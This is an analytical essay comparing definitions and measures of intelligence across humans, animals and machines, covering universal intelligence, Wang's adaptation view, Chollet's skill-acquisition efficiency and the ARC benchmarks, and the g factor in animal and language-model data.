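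The formula contains no species-specific trait if the reference machine is left open, but it can't rank agents until a machine is chosen, and the ranking then reflects the viewpoint built into that machine. The viewpoint need not belong to a species. Legg and Veness suggest, for instance, a moderately complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would suit a bat, a human or an alien about equally well. This would still be a choice, and anyone claiming that one agent is more intelligent than another would have to state it, just as Aguilera Briones asks people who say "better than a human" to state which humans they mean. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

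### Incomputable scores and unfamiliar environments

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, even with a fixed machine, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition differs from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they instead defined it as a sequence that passes a certain list of checks, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passes them all. It is better to keep the definition and improve the tests.

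Legg and Veness avoided calculating K. They generated programs at random in a tiny language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so they automatically get more weight. With up to 10,000 sampled programs for each agent and long enough trials, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acts at random (which scored zero) up to a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials the approximation of AIXI did relatively worse because it learns slowly.

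A different worry is that the environments with the most weight resemble nothing that any creature meets. When Legg and Veness looked at some of theirs, they found that programs with fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and that by 30 symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This is less damaging than it sounds, since there are up to about 10³⁰ programs within that limit and some of their environments could be quite rich. But rich environments can still be unlike natural ones. An animal that is superb at finding food in a forest could score badly because forests take a very long program to describe.

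Legg and Hutter would say that the weights reward good reasoning from limited evidence, which is useful in forests too. They reject the No Free Lunch objection for a similar reason, since the theorem assumes that all environments count equally. Another reply is to change the weights. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests measuring complexity relative to some body of world knowledge, so that environments that are simple for someone with that knowledge count for more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) is part of a line of work on environments that contain other agents, as most animals' surroundings do.

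These changes make the measure more relevant to life on Earth but less neutral. World knowledge has to come from a particular kind of knower, and tests with many other agents favour social creatures over solitary ones. Some loss of neutrality may be acceptable, since the original weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

### Humans and a learning program on the same test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could score any biological or artificial system, whatever its speed or intelligence. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped develop the C-test, which asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades each sequence by its complexity. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an IQ test. Other researchers then found that relatively simple programs could do well on some typical IQ tests, so intelligence had to involve more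 than continuing such sequences. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore proposed a test that uses environments in which the subject acts.

They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to the subject. The test replaces K with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Unlike K, a computer can calculate Levin's measure. Environments also have to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random can expect a total reward of zero. The environments designed for the test have no heavens or hells, which rules out the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof, although a biased choice could presumably still favour some agents in milder ways. According to the project's web page, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*,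 the ultimate goal was to measure apes, humans and machines in one practical way. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a master's thesis from the project (Insa Cabrera, 2011), adds extraterrestrials to the list, with a question mark.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates the table based on the rewards it receives.

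Each test had seven exercises in which the subject moved around a small set of connected cells, from three cells in the first exercise to nine in the last. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The subject could see both but had to work out which was which and where they would go next. The exercises lasted 20 to 80 steps each, 350 steps in total, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them an unfair hint.

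On a reward scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans 0.237. The difference was not significant overall (p = 0.506) or for any particular size of space. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, and this correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the humans (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought that the test was probably not general enough and that its results did not represent the real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and people. They had greatly simplified the environments, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the subject did. They had also tuned Q-learning beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of the same kind. The sample was small, but they doubted that longer or harder exercises would help the humans, who already found some patterns very difficult. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random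 patterns suited algorithms better than people.

The researchers judged the test by whether it put humans clearly above Q-learning. The thesis from the same project had explicitly required differences in score to match the expected differences in intelligence. This expectation doesn't depend on making human intelligence the standard. People learn languages, trades and sciences that a program filling in a table of rewards does not, so the evidence comes from a much wider range of environments than the seven in the test.

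Someone committed to universal intelligence could instead accept the scores. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether humans would do much better than learning programs. The experiment can't settle that question because it tested only spaces of three to nine cells with two characters walking in loops, a very small sample of all computable environments.

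## The ability to learn new skills

The tie between Q-learning and the human volunteers is less surprising given that the researchers had tuned Q-learning beforehand, while the people had no comparable preparation. A score reflects both what a system works out for itself and what its developers gave it in advance. With enough built-in rules or training data, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Several researchers have concluded that intelligence is what produces skills, and that skills are only evidence of it.

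A definition based on learning new skills doesn't need to list what any species can do. An octopus that learns to open a jar and a child who learns to read acquire very different skills, but one can describe both as learners in the same terms.

Skill and intelligence are easy to confuse because they go together in people. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) explains that people have fairly similar innate abilities, so whoever solves more problems on an IQ test is probably also the better learner. This inference fails for computers, because someone can build a program that does well on the test but can't do or learn anything else. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang therefore uses "skill" or "expertise" for the ability to solve particular problems and "intelligence" for the general ability to acquire skills.

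### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang has defined intelligence in essentially the same way since 1995, as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is sufficient for a problem when the system knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and resources are sufficient when the system has enough time to run that procedure. Both are usually sufficient for a program that sorts a list, but a doctor in a busy emergency department often lacks the time and a perfect procedure.

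Wang breaks this down into three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing time. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. And it must be open to tasks of any content, including ones beyond its current skills. The doctor meets all three, since her attention is limited, patients keep arriving while she treats others, and the next one may have a condition she has never seen. A system's senses or language may limit the signals it can take in, but it can't reject tasks because they are too hard. This sets Wang's idea apart from Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which a system could satisfy by accepting only problems it can already handle.

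Wang uses "adaptation" more narrowly than biologists do. It happens within one system's lifetime and depends on that system's experience, so evolution by natural selection doesn't count. It also refers to the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A bird that has found food at the same feeder every morning for a month adapts by flying there first. If the owner has moved the feeder overnight, the bird goes hungry, but its behaviour is still adaptive because it made good use of past experience.

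Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang, suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in defining intelligence, as it does when people talk about animals and human experts. They have a point, because a learner that revised its beliefs sensibly after every failure but never managed to do anything would be an odd example of intelligence. One could keep most of Wang's idea by looking at results across many environments where the past is a fair guide to the future, and ignoring bad luck in any single case.

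Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who leave resource limits out of their definition because people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not. Few people would call it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is more or less how AIXI works. He thinks their definition describes something different, not that it's wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks Wang's definition among those closest to a consensus definition that covers both people and non-human agents.

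### Instinct, learning and the narrower kinds

Wang considers constant ability the opposite of intelligence. It takes the form of instinct in animals and computation in computers, where the same input always produces the same output. Neither is necessarily worse than intelligence. Instinct is simpler and uses fewer resources in a world that hardly changes, and neither instinct nor intelligence helps in a completely chaotic one. Intelligence works better in between, where things change slowly enough for experience to be useful.

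Researchers who study animal behaviour already draw much the same line, between behaviour an animal inherits from its species and behaviour it learns. The distinction doesn't depend on how complex the behaviour is or how closely it resembles ours. A dog that learns to expect food at a certain signal has gained a small piece of causal knowledge from its own experience, and this counts as intelligence. Building a web is far more intricate, but spiders do it mostly by instinct. Inherited and learned behaviour are often mixed in practice, for instance when a young animal matures and learns at the same time.

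The definition also agrees with a long tradition in human psychology. Jean Piaget called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". Psychologists seldom mention insufficient knowledge or time in their definitions. Wang thinks this is because they compare people with one another, and everyone has those limits, so the limits need stating only when the comparison includes machines. The definition leaves out details of human development. People who don't learn certain skills by a certain age find them very hard to learn later, but a computer that didn't develop from a simpler system may have no such deadline.

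A company or a country can also count as a single system with its own goals, knowledge and actions. Its fixed routines correspond to instinct, and it can also learn, as a hospital does when it changes its procedures after a run of infections. Its behaviour is often more than the sum or average of what its members do. Aliens would qualify if they could adapt to a new environment.

The definition serves as a design goal for computers. Wang's own attempt to meet it is NARS, a reasoning system with built-in rules of inference. NARS gets most of its beliefs and skills from experience and can revise them at any time. Such a machine would not have human experience, so Wang sees no reason to expect it to behave like a human.

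The definition excludes calculators, sorting programs, and much of what people call AI, such as a chess program that always searches by the same fixed procedure, however well it plays. *A General Theory of Intelligence* concludes that most existing AI projects don't aim to build intelligent systems in this sense and largely belong to computer science. Wang's 2019 paper adds that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece.

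Wang's definition does well on the nesting conditions. It contains no human trait, it excludes many things, and one gets the narrower kinds by specifying what a system has built in and what sort of experience it has. Narrow learners are harder to place. A thermostat that learns when its owners get up also adapts with limited data, but its restriction to one sort of task seems to exclude it. A honeybee learns which flowers are worth visiting, but it can't take on much else either. Wang allows degrees of intelligence, ranking a system higher if it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input or uses its resources more efficiently. But *A General Theory of Intelligence* concedes that this ranking works only among comparable systems, and it isn't clear that a bee and a thermostat are comparable.

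### Chollet's measure

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence more quantitatively, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues explained this idea by comparing two agents that learn a new task equally well. The more intelligent agent is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage.

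A skill is a level of performance at a task, and the scope is the set of tasks the measure averages over. The other terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length in Legg and Hutter's formula. L is the length of the shortest program that performs a task at some target level.

- **Priors (P)** are the part of that program that the learner has before it starts, as a fraction of L.
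- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information that the learner receives during practice, also divided by L. Information that it fails to absorb counts again when it is repeated, so E can be greater than 1.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the fraction of the program that remains unexplained by the learner's priors and the best solution to the practice material. If the final test only repeats the practice, GD is 0.

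For one task and one course of practice, the score is

GD / (P + E).

The full measure averages this over the possible courses of practice, weights each task by how valuable the skill is, and then averages the results across all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose Ada and Ben take up an unfamiliar card game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Each starts with 100 of those bits, perhaps because both have played other card games. Half of the program concerns situations that neither their prior knowledge nor the practice games cover. Ada plays well after receiving 400 bits of relevant information, while Ben needs 1,900 because he has to see the same things several times. A third player is a computer program that needs only 50 bits of practice, but its developer built in 900 of the 1,000 bits, so at most 100 are new to it.

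| Learner | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Computer program | 0.9 | 0.05 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.11 |

All three now play equally well. The computer program practised least but still has the lowest score for learning ability, because most of its skill came from its developer.

No program can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that no program can calculate universal intelligence. The formula also counts only information, leaving out the time, computing power and energy that are central to Wang's definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls Chollet's definition a good step but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition. By Carnap's criteria, a definition narrower than the everyday notion would be acceptable if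 it were fruitful enough.

Juliani and colleagues like the definition because it doesn't depend on specific skills such as tool use or speech, which suit human hands and vocal cords. But their own example shows that a comparison can still favor humans. Chimpanzees learn sign language much more slowly than people do, which Juliani and colleagues take to suggest that chimpanzees are less intelligent in that domain. But children may well be born with a readiness for language. Chollet's formula would count this readiness as a prior and lower the human score, so the chimpanzees' slow progress could reflect weaker priors rather than less efficient learning.

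### Human tasks and human priors

Chollet considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense. It covers the range of tasks that human life presents, and people can be surprisingly bad at tasks outside that range. For example, they are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

He also limited the scope of his measure to human tasks, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to compare machines with people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of expectations that humans probably have from birth. These expectations are about objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that pursue goals,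 small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles don't require language or school knowledge.

Chollet argues that nobody can measure intelligence without choosing a scope. No learner does well on every possible task, so comparing two learners makes sense only on tasks they share. The comparison is fair only if they also start with similar priors. People know the human range and can check performance within it, but we could not recognise or judge an intelligence whose abilities lay entirely outside that range.

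This is a good reason to build a test around humans but a weaker reason to define intelligence around them. A measurement needs a scope, but the same formula could average over the tasks that octopuses face. The requirement of similar priors is also practical. The formula accounts for priors, so in principle it can compare learners that start with different ones, but nobody knows how to measure the priors of a person or a language model in bits. ARC therefore tries to make them equal. Core Knowledge isn't exclusively human either, since newly hatched chicks can keep track of hidden objects and small numbers.

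Chollet's definition contains no species-specific trait because it leaves the scope of tasks open. Setting the scope to human tasks gives human-like intelligence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a human scope from the start. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That defines human-level learning, and it needs something like Chollet's open version as its general concept.

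### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest version of the test, which consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that humans can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The test therefore measures how quickly a player learns as well as whether it succeeds.

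Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, as of May. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different setups, followed in September. In November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. That list doesn't include the setup used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two scores.

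ARC Prize ran Astra in two setups, at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
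| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second setup than with maximum effort in the first. The article also warns against a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two figures come from different setups.

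OpenAI had already complained about Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

Learning includes remembering what one has found out, so anyone who measures it has to decide which forms of memory count as part of the learner. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their earlier moves. A setup that erases a model's reasoning and leaves only its notes is harsher than theirs, so Astra's higher score is probably the better one to compare with theirs. The lower score partly measures how well Astra judges what to write down.

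With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency. But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Astra also started with everything it had learned in training. Chollet's formula would put the relevant part of that in the denominator, as it would for a person's innate knowledge and life experience. Nobody has estimated either amount, so the scores don't establish whether Astra or people are more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

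Success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 2.55% on the third. The model's setup may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the worry that developers can train a system for one type of puzzle without making it a good learner in general.

### The artificial scientist

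ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have closed-ended goals and mechanics, unlike much of the real world. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has proposed a more open-ended standard. In a 2025 overview of the field, he treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking, design experiments that could answer them, and change course when results are unexpected, all with limited time and money.

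This fits the pattern of general concept and distinguishing condition quite neatly. Adaptation is the general concept, and the breadth that science demands picks out the broad kind. An octopus adapts but doesn't do science, so it has intelligence without having broad intelligence. The alien physicists who cannot interpret images would qualify easily. People who lived before there was any science are a harder case, and to include them one has to read the definition as requiring the capacity to learn science rather than its actual practice. (Goldfeder and colleagues also emphasise adaptation in their proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, but they favour specialised systems.)

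In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The AGI Society points out that an internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Scientists also have to choose which questions to work on, and mathematicians had posed this one long before. The proof is therefore strong evidence of problem-solving ability but weak evidence that either model can choose good questions.

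### A capable system that has stopped learning

Suppose developers train a machine for years until it diagnoses illnesses, drafts contracts and designs bridges better than almost anyone, then permanently fix its responses. Wang's definition implies that the machine is highly skilled but has no intelligence, because its ability is constant. Chollet's formula gives it zero on any task that contains nothing new for it. On this view, the training process may have been intelligent even though the finished machine is not.

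Many people would find it hard to accept that a system unable to learn new skills has no intelligence. We call a surgeon intelligent for what she can do, and wouldn't take it back if she stopped picking up new techniques at sixty, though she could still learn if she had to. A closer parallel to a system that can't learn is a person whose brain injury prevents new long-term memories from forming. He may still follow an argument, solve an unfamiliar puzzle and use the answer for the next few minutes, and it would be strange to say that he had no intelligence.

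Current language models resemble this patient more than they resemble the fixed machine. Using a model doesn't normally change its trained parameters, but Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and applied them in later moves. Within a session, it can respond differently to the same situation depending on what happened earlier, which Wang treats as the mark of an intelligent system. What it learned is lost after the session unless something stores it. Wang's complaint about deep learning therefore still partly applies to lasting changes to the network, but much less to learning within a session.

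Whether the fixed machine counts as intelligent depends largely on how it handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. If it fails on every case outside its training, it seems merely skilled, like a calculator. If it can reason its way to a solution, it gets credit for generalising under Chollet's measure, even if it retains nothing afterwards. Wang would still exclude it, because it would solve the same problem in the same way every time. That seems too strict, since a person who had forgotten solving a puzzle might also solve it the same way again, and would have needed intelligence both times.

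## A common factor in test scores

The definitions so far concern what a single system can do or learn. Psychologists who study mental ability usually start with a population instead. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and proposed that one general ability explains this pattern. On this approach, general intelligence is whatever makes people's scores on different kinds of tests correlate.

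Nothing in that definition is specific to humans. Researchers can look for the same pattern in mice, pigeons or computer programs, using tests suited to each. They need only a population whose members differ from one another.

### Correlations and shares of variance

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from −1, where high scores on one test go with low scores on the other, through 0, where they are unrelated, to 1. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. These are the correlations for four of them:

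| | Everyday events | Maths word problems | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday events | 1 | | | |
| Maths word problems | 0.58 | 1 | | |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The next step is to find the single weighted total of the scores that best captures the differences between individuals. In human data, this total is the g factor. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the factor's strength is the share of all the variation in scores (the variance) that it accounts for.

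If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share for the first principal component, the simplest version of such a total, is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variance specific to one test and gives somewhat lower figures. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Small sets of tests need care because the first component can be large even when the tests are unrelated. With k tests and r = 0, its share is 1/k, which is 33% for three tests.

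### Mice, monkeys and birds

The evidence in animals is best for rodents. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the studies and found that a common factor generally explains 30 to 40% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) gives a figure of 38 to 43% for one set of five learning tasks that researchers have often given to mice. Mice that score high on the factor also tend to have better working memory and selective attention, and to do better on tests of simple reasoning. Training their working memory raised their scores. Several studies checked whether the factor merely separates calm mice from anxious ones, and found that it doesn't.

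Researchers have tested primates much less. In one study of rhesus macaques, a single component explained 48% of the variance across six tasks. The study was designed to examine mental decline with age, and if old monkeys do worse on every task, ageing alone could produce part of the correlation between tasks.

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task the monkeys had to reach around a transparent barrier for a piece of cereal, and in another they had to catch a raisin swinging on a cable tie. Every task loaded positively on the common factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54. The square of a loading is the share of that task's variance that the factor explains, and this share averaged about 13% across the tasks. Some tasks gave unreliable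 scores, so the true figure may be higher.

The evidence from birds is mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and reacting quickly. With all the tasks included, the scores split into two components of similar size. Without the reaction-time task, every remaining measure loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 or 45% of the variance. They had a reason to exclude that task, because they could not separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. But learning pairs of pictures had a loading of only 0.25 or 0.16 on the first component, depending on the stage of training, so this supposedly general factor mostly reflected performance on the other two tasks.

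Song sparrows are an exception among the birds tested earlier, because they showed two factors and some tasks did not load on the first. Their performance also varies considerably from year to year, which would hide any common factor. In contrast, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, found a single factor that explained 59.5% of the variance in 38 wild pied babblers. The researchers used only three tasks and warn that their factor need not be the same as human g.

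### Whether the tests share a cause

Suppose a mind contains 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Human test scores correlate roughly as strongly, but this mind has no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility in 1916, and it has not been ruled out.

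Other explanations also don't require a general ability. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which mental processes start out independent and then help one another develop, as when a better memory makes it easier to learn words and a larger vocabulary makes remembering easier. Soravia and colleagues point out that many animal tests depend on associative learning. An animal that is quick to connect a colour with food will do well on most of them, even if it has no other talent.

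Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean reasoning ability and flexible behaviour, and treat the statistical factor as a possible estimate of it that needs checking in each species. Several commentators objected even to this qualified use in replies published with the article. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so we can learn nothing from it about how minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, complained that the article describes general intelligence in several ways that are not equivalent.

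Positive correlations cannot establish a single cause, as the critics say. But in mice, training one capacity also raised performance on a range of tasks, which makes a shared cause more likely. This doesn't show that pigeons or people have the same one. The tests also differ between species, since researchers almost always test birds on holding back an impulsive response and have rarely looked at how that ability relates to g in people.

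### Language models

The pattern is stronger in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Besides the general factor, they had expected four narrower ones, matching four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but they found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

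The tests may explain part of the difference between models and people. A model can answer thousands of questions, while a person gets tired after a few dozen, so the model's scores contain less noise. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests also included no spatial tasks, and a narrower set of tests tends to give higher correlations. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only how much a model has absorbed from its training.

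Another explanation is that newer models are better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analyses use four or five benchmarks and at most 22 models. With five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, the first component still explained 77%, so progress accounts for some of the pattern but not most of it.

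Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming:

| Period of release | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the first period, most companies followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. The last period began when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer thinks that companies then began to specialise and that this weakened the common factor.

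The samples are too small to establish this. The 64% comes from four models, too few for any significance test. With five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, but each figure comes from only seven models. A correlation of 0.90 measured on eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the drop to 0.73 could easily be chance. The older benchmarks had also become too easy. Once nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate across benchmarks.

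To see how large a first component chance can produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times. The real first component was clearly larger than chance in every group big enough to test, and a second component never was. (With 22 models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of about 45% or more. The pigeons' component was about that size with fewer subjects, so it may be chance too.)

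A larger and more recent sample shows no collapse. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. This analysis doesn't control for improvement over time, so it can't rule out a decline among the newest models. The result also depends on the benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the average correlation was only 0.56 and language modelling and reasoning formed separate factors.

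### Identical agents and narrow populations

A thousand copies of one program that can learn physics, law and cookery equally well would all get the same scores, so there would be no differences to correlate and no g factor. A planet with a single inhabitant would have no g factor either, however clever that inhabitant was. But if 500 chess programs differed only in the speed of their computers, their scores on openings, endgames and tactics would rise and fall together almost perfectly. That population would have a very strong common factor even though its members could only play chess.

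The g factor describes how the members of a population differ, not how broad any member's abilities are. An individual's score on it shows only where that individual stands among the others. Adding many copies of one odd specialist to the sample could change the factor completely without changing any other member's abilities. This is a serious problem for a definition of broad intelligence, which should apply to an alien or a machine whether or not it has peers.

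A defender can reply that the correlations are only evidence, and that general intelligence is the capacity that causes them. Each of the thousand copies could then have the capacity even though no statistic would reveal it. This answers the objection about identical agents, but the defender still has to specify what the capacity is. The cause of the correlations might be working memory in mice, the amount of training in language models and computer speed in chess programs, and these have little in common.

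Whether a common factor appears also depends on which tests researchers choose. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave 31 pheasant chicks nine tasks, including catching a worm attached to the second hand of a clock. The nine tasks together showed no common factor stronger than expected by chance. The researchers then tried every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 gave a significant factor, which explained 29 to 36% of the variance, about as much as other researchers had reported as general intelligence in animals. Chance alone would give about four such sets, though the sets overlap too much for an exact comparison. A researcher who used only one of those 14 sets could have concluded that pheasants have a g factor.

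Krakauer cites work on human test scores showing that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. So for people, the choice of tests matters little as long as the tests are varied. But people designed all of those tests for other people, and the agreement may not hold for a wider range of tasks or minds.

### A measure of one agent's generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure of generality that can be calculated for a single agent. They start from the idea that every real agent has limited resources, so no agent can solve everything. A fully general agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty and may fail beyond it, while a specialist solves some hard tasks but fails at easy ones.

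Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the proportion of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. The agent's capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

A second quantity gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

From these two comes the spread, which is zero when all the successes sit below a sharp cut-off:

S = √(2M − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S. The smaller the spread, the more general the agent.

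Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that four agents all have a capability of 5:

| What the agent solves | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If there were equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, an ordinary average would give all four agents the same score. To compare results between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of their measure that runs from −1 to 1. On that scale the first agent in the table gets 1, the third gets 0 and the last gets −1.

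They applied the measure to data from people, animals and machines. On letter series such as a, d, g, j, 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. The programs solved some difficult series with arithmetic patterns but failed on easy series of other types, as one would expect of specialists.

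In a test of recognising distorted images, people were both the most capable and the most general, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. Only people and macaques were consistently good on the easiest images. Ten rats that had to remember up to 71 smells averaged only 0.28 for generality, because their success hardly depended on the number of smells. The average for 53 orangutans on tasks about the physical world was 0.74. These averages depend partly on how well each difficulty scale fits the subjects, so they don't show that orangutans are more general than people.

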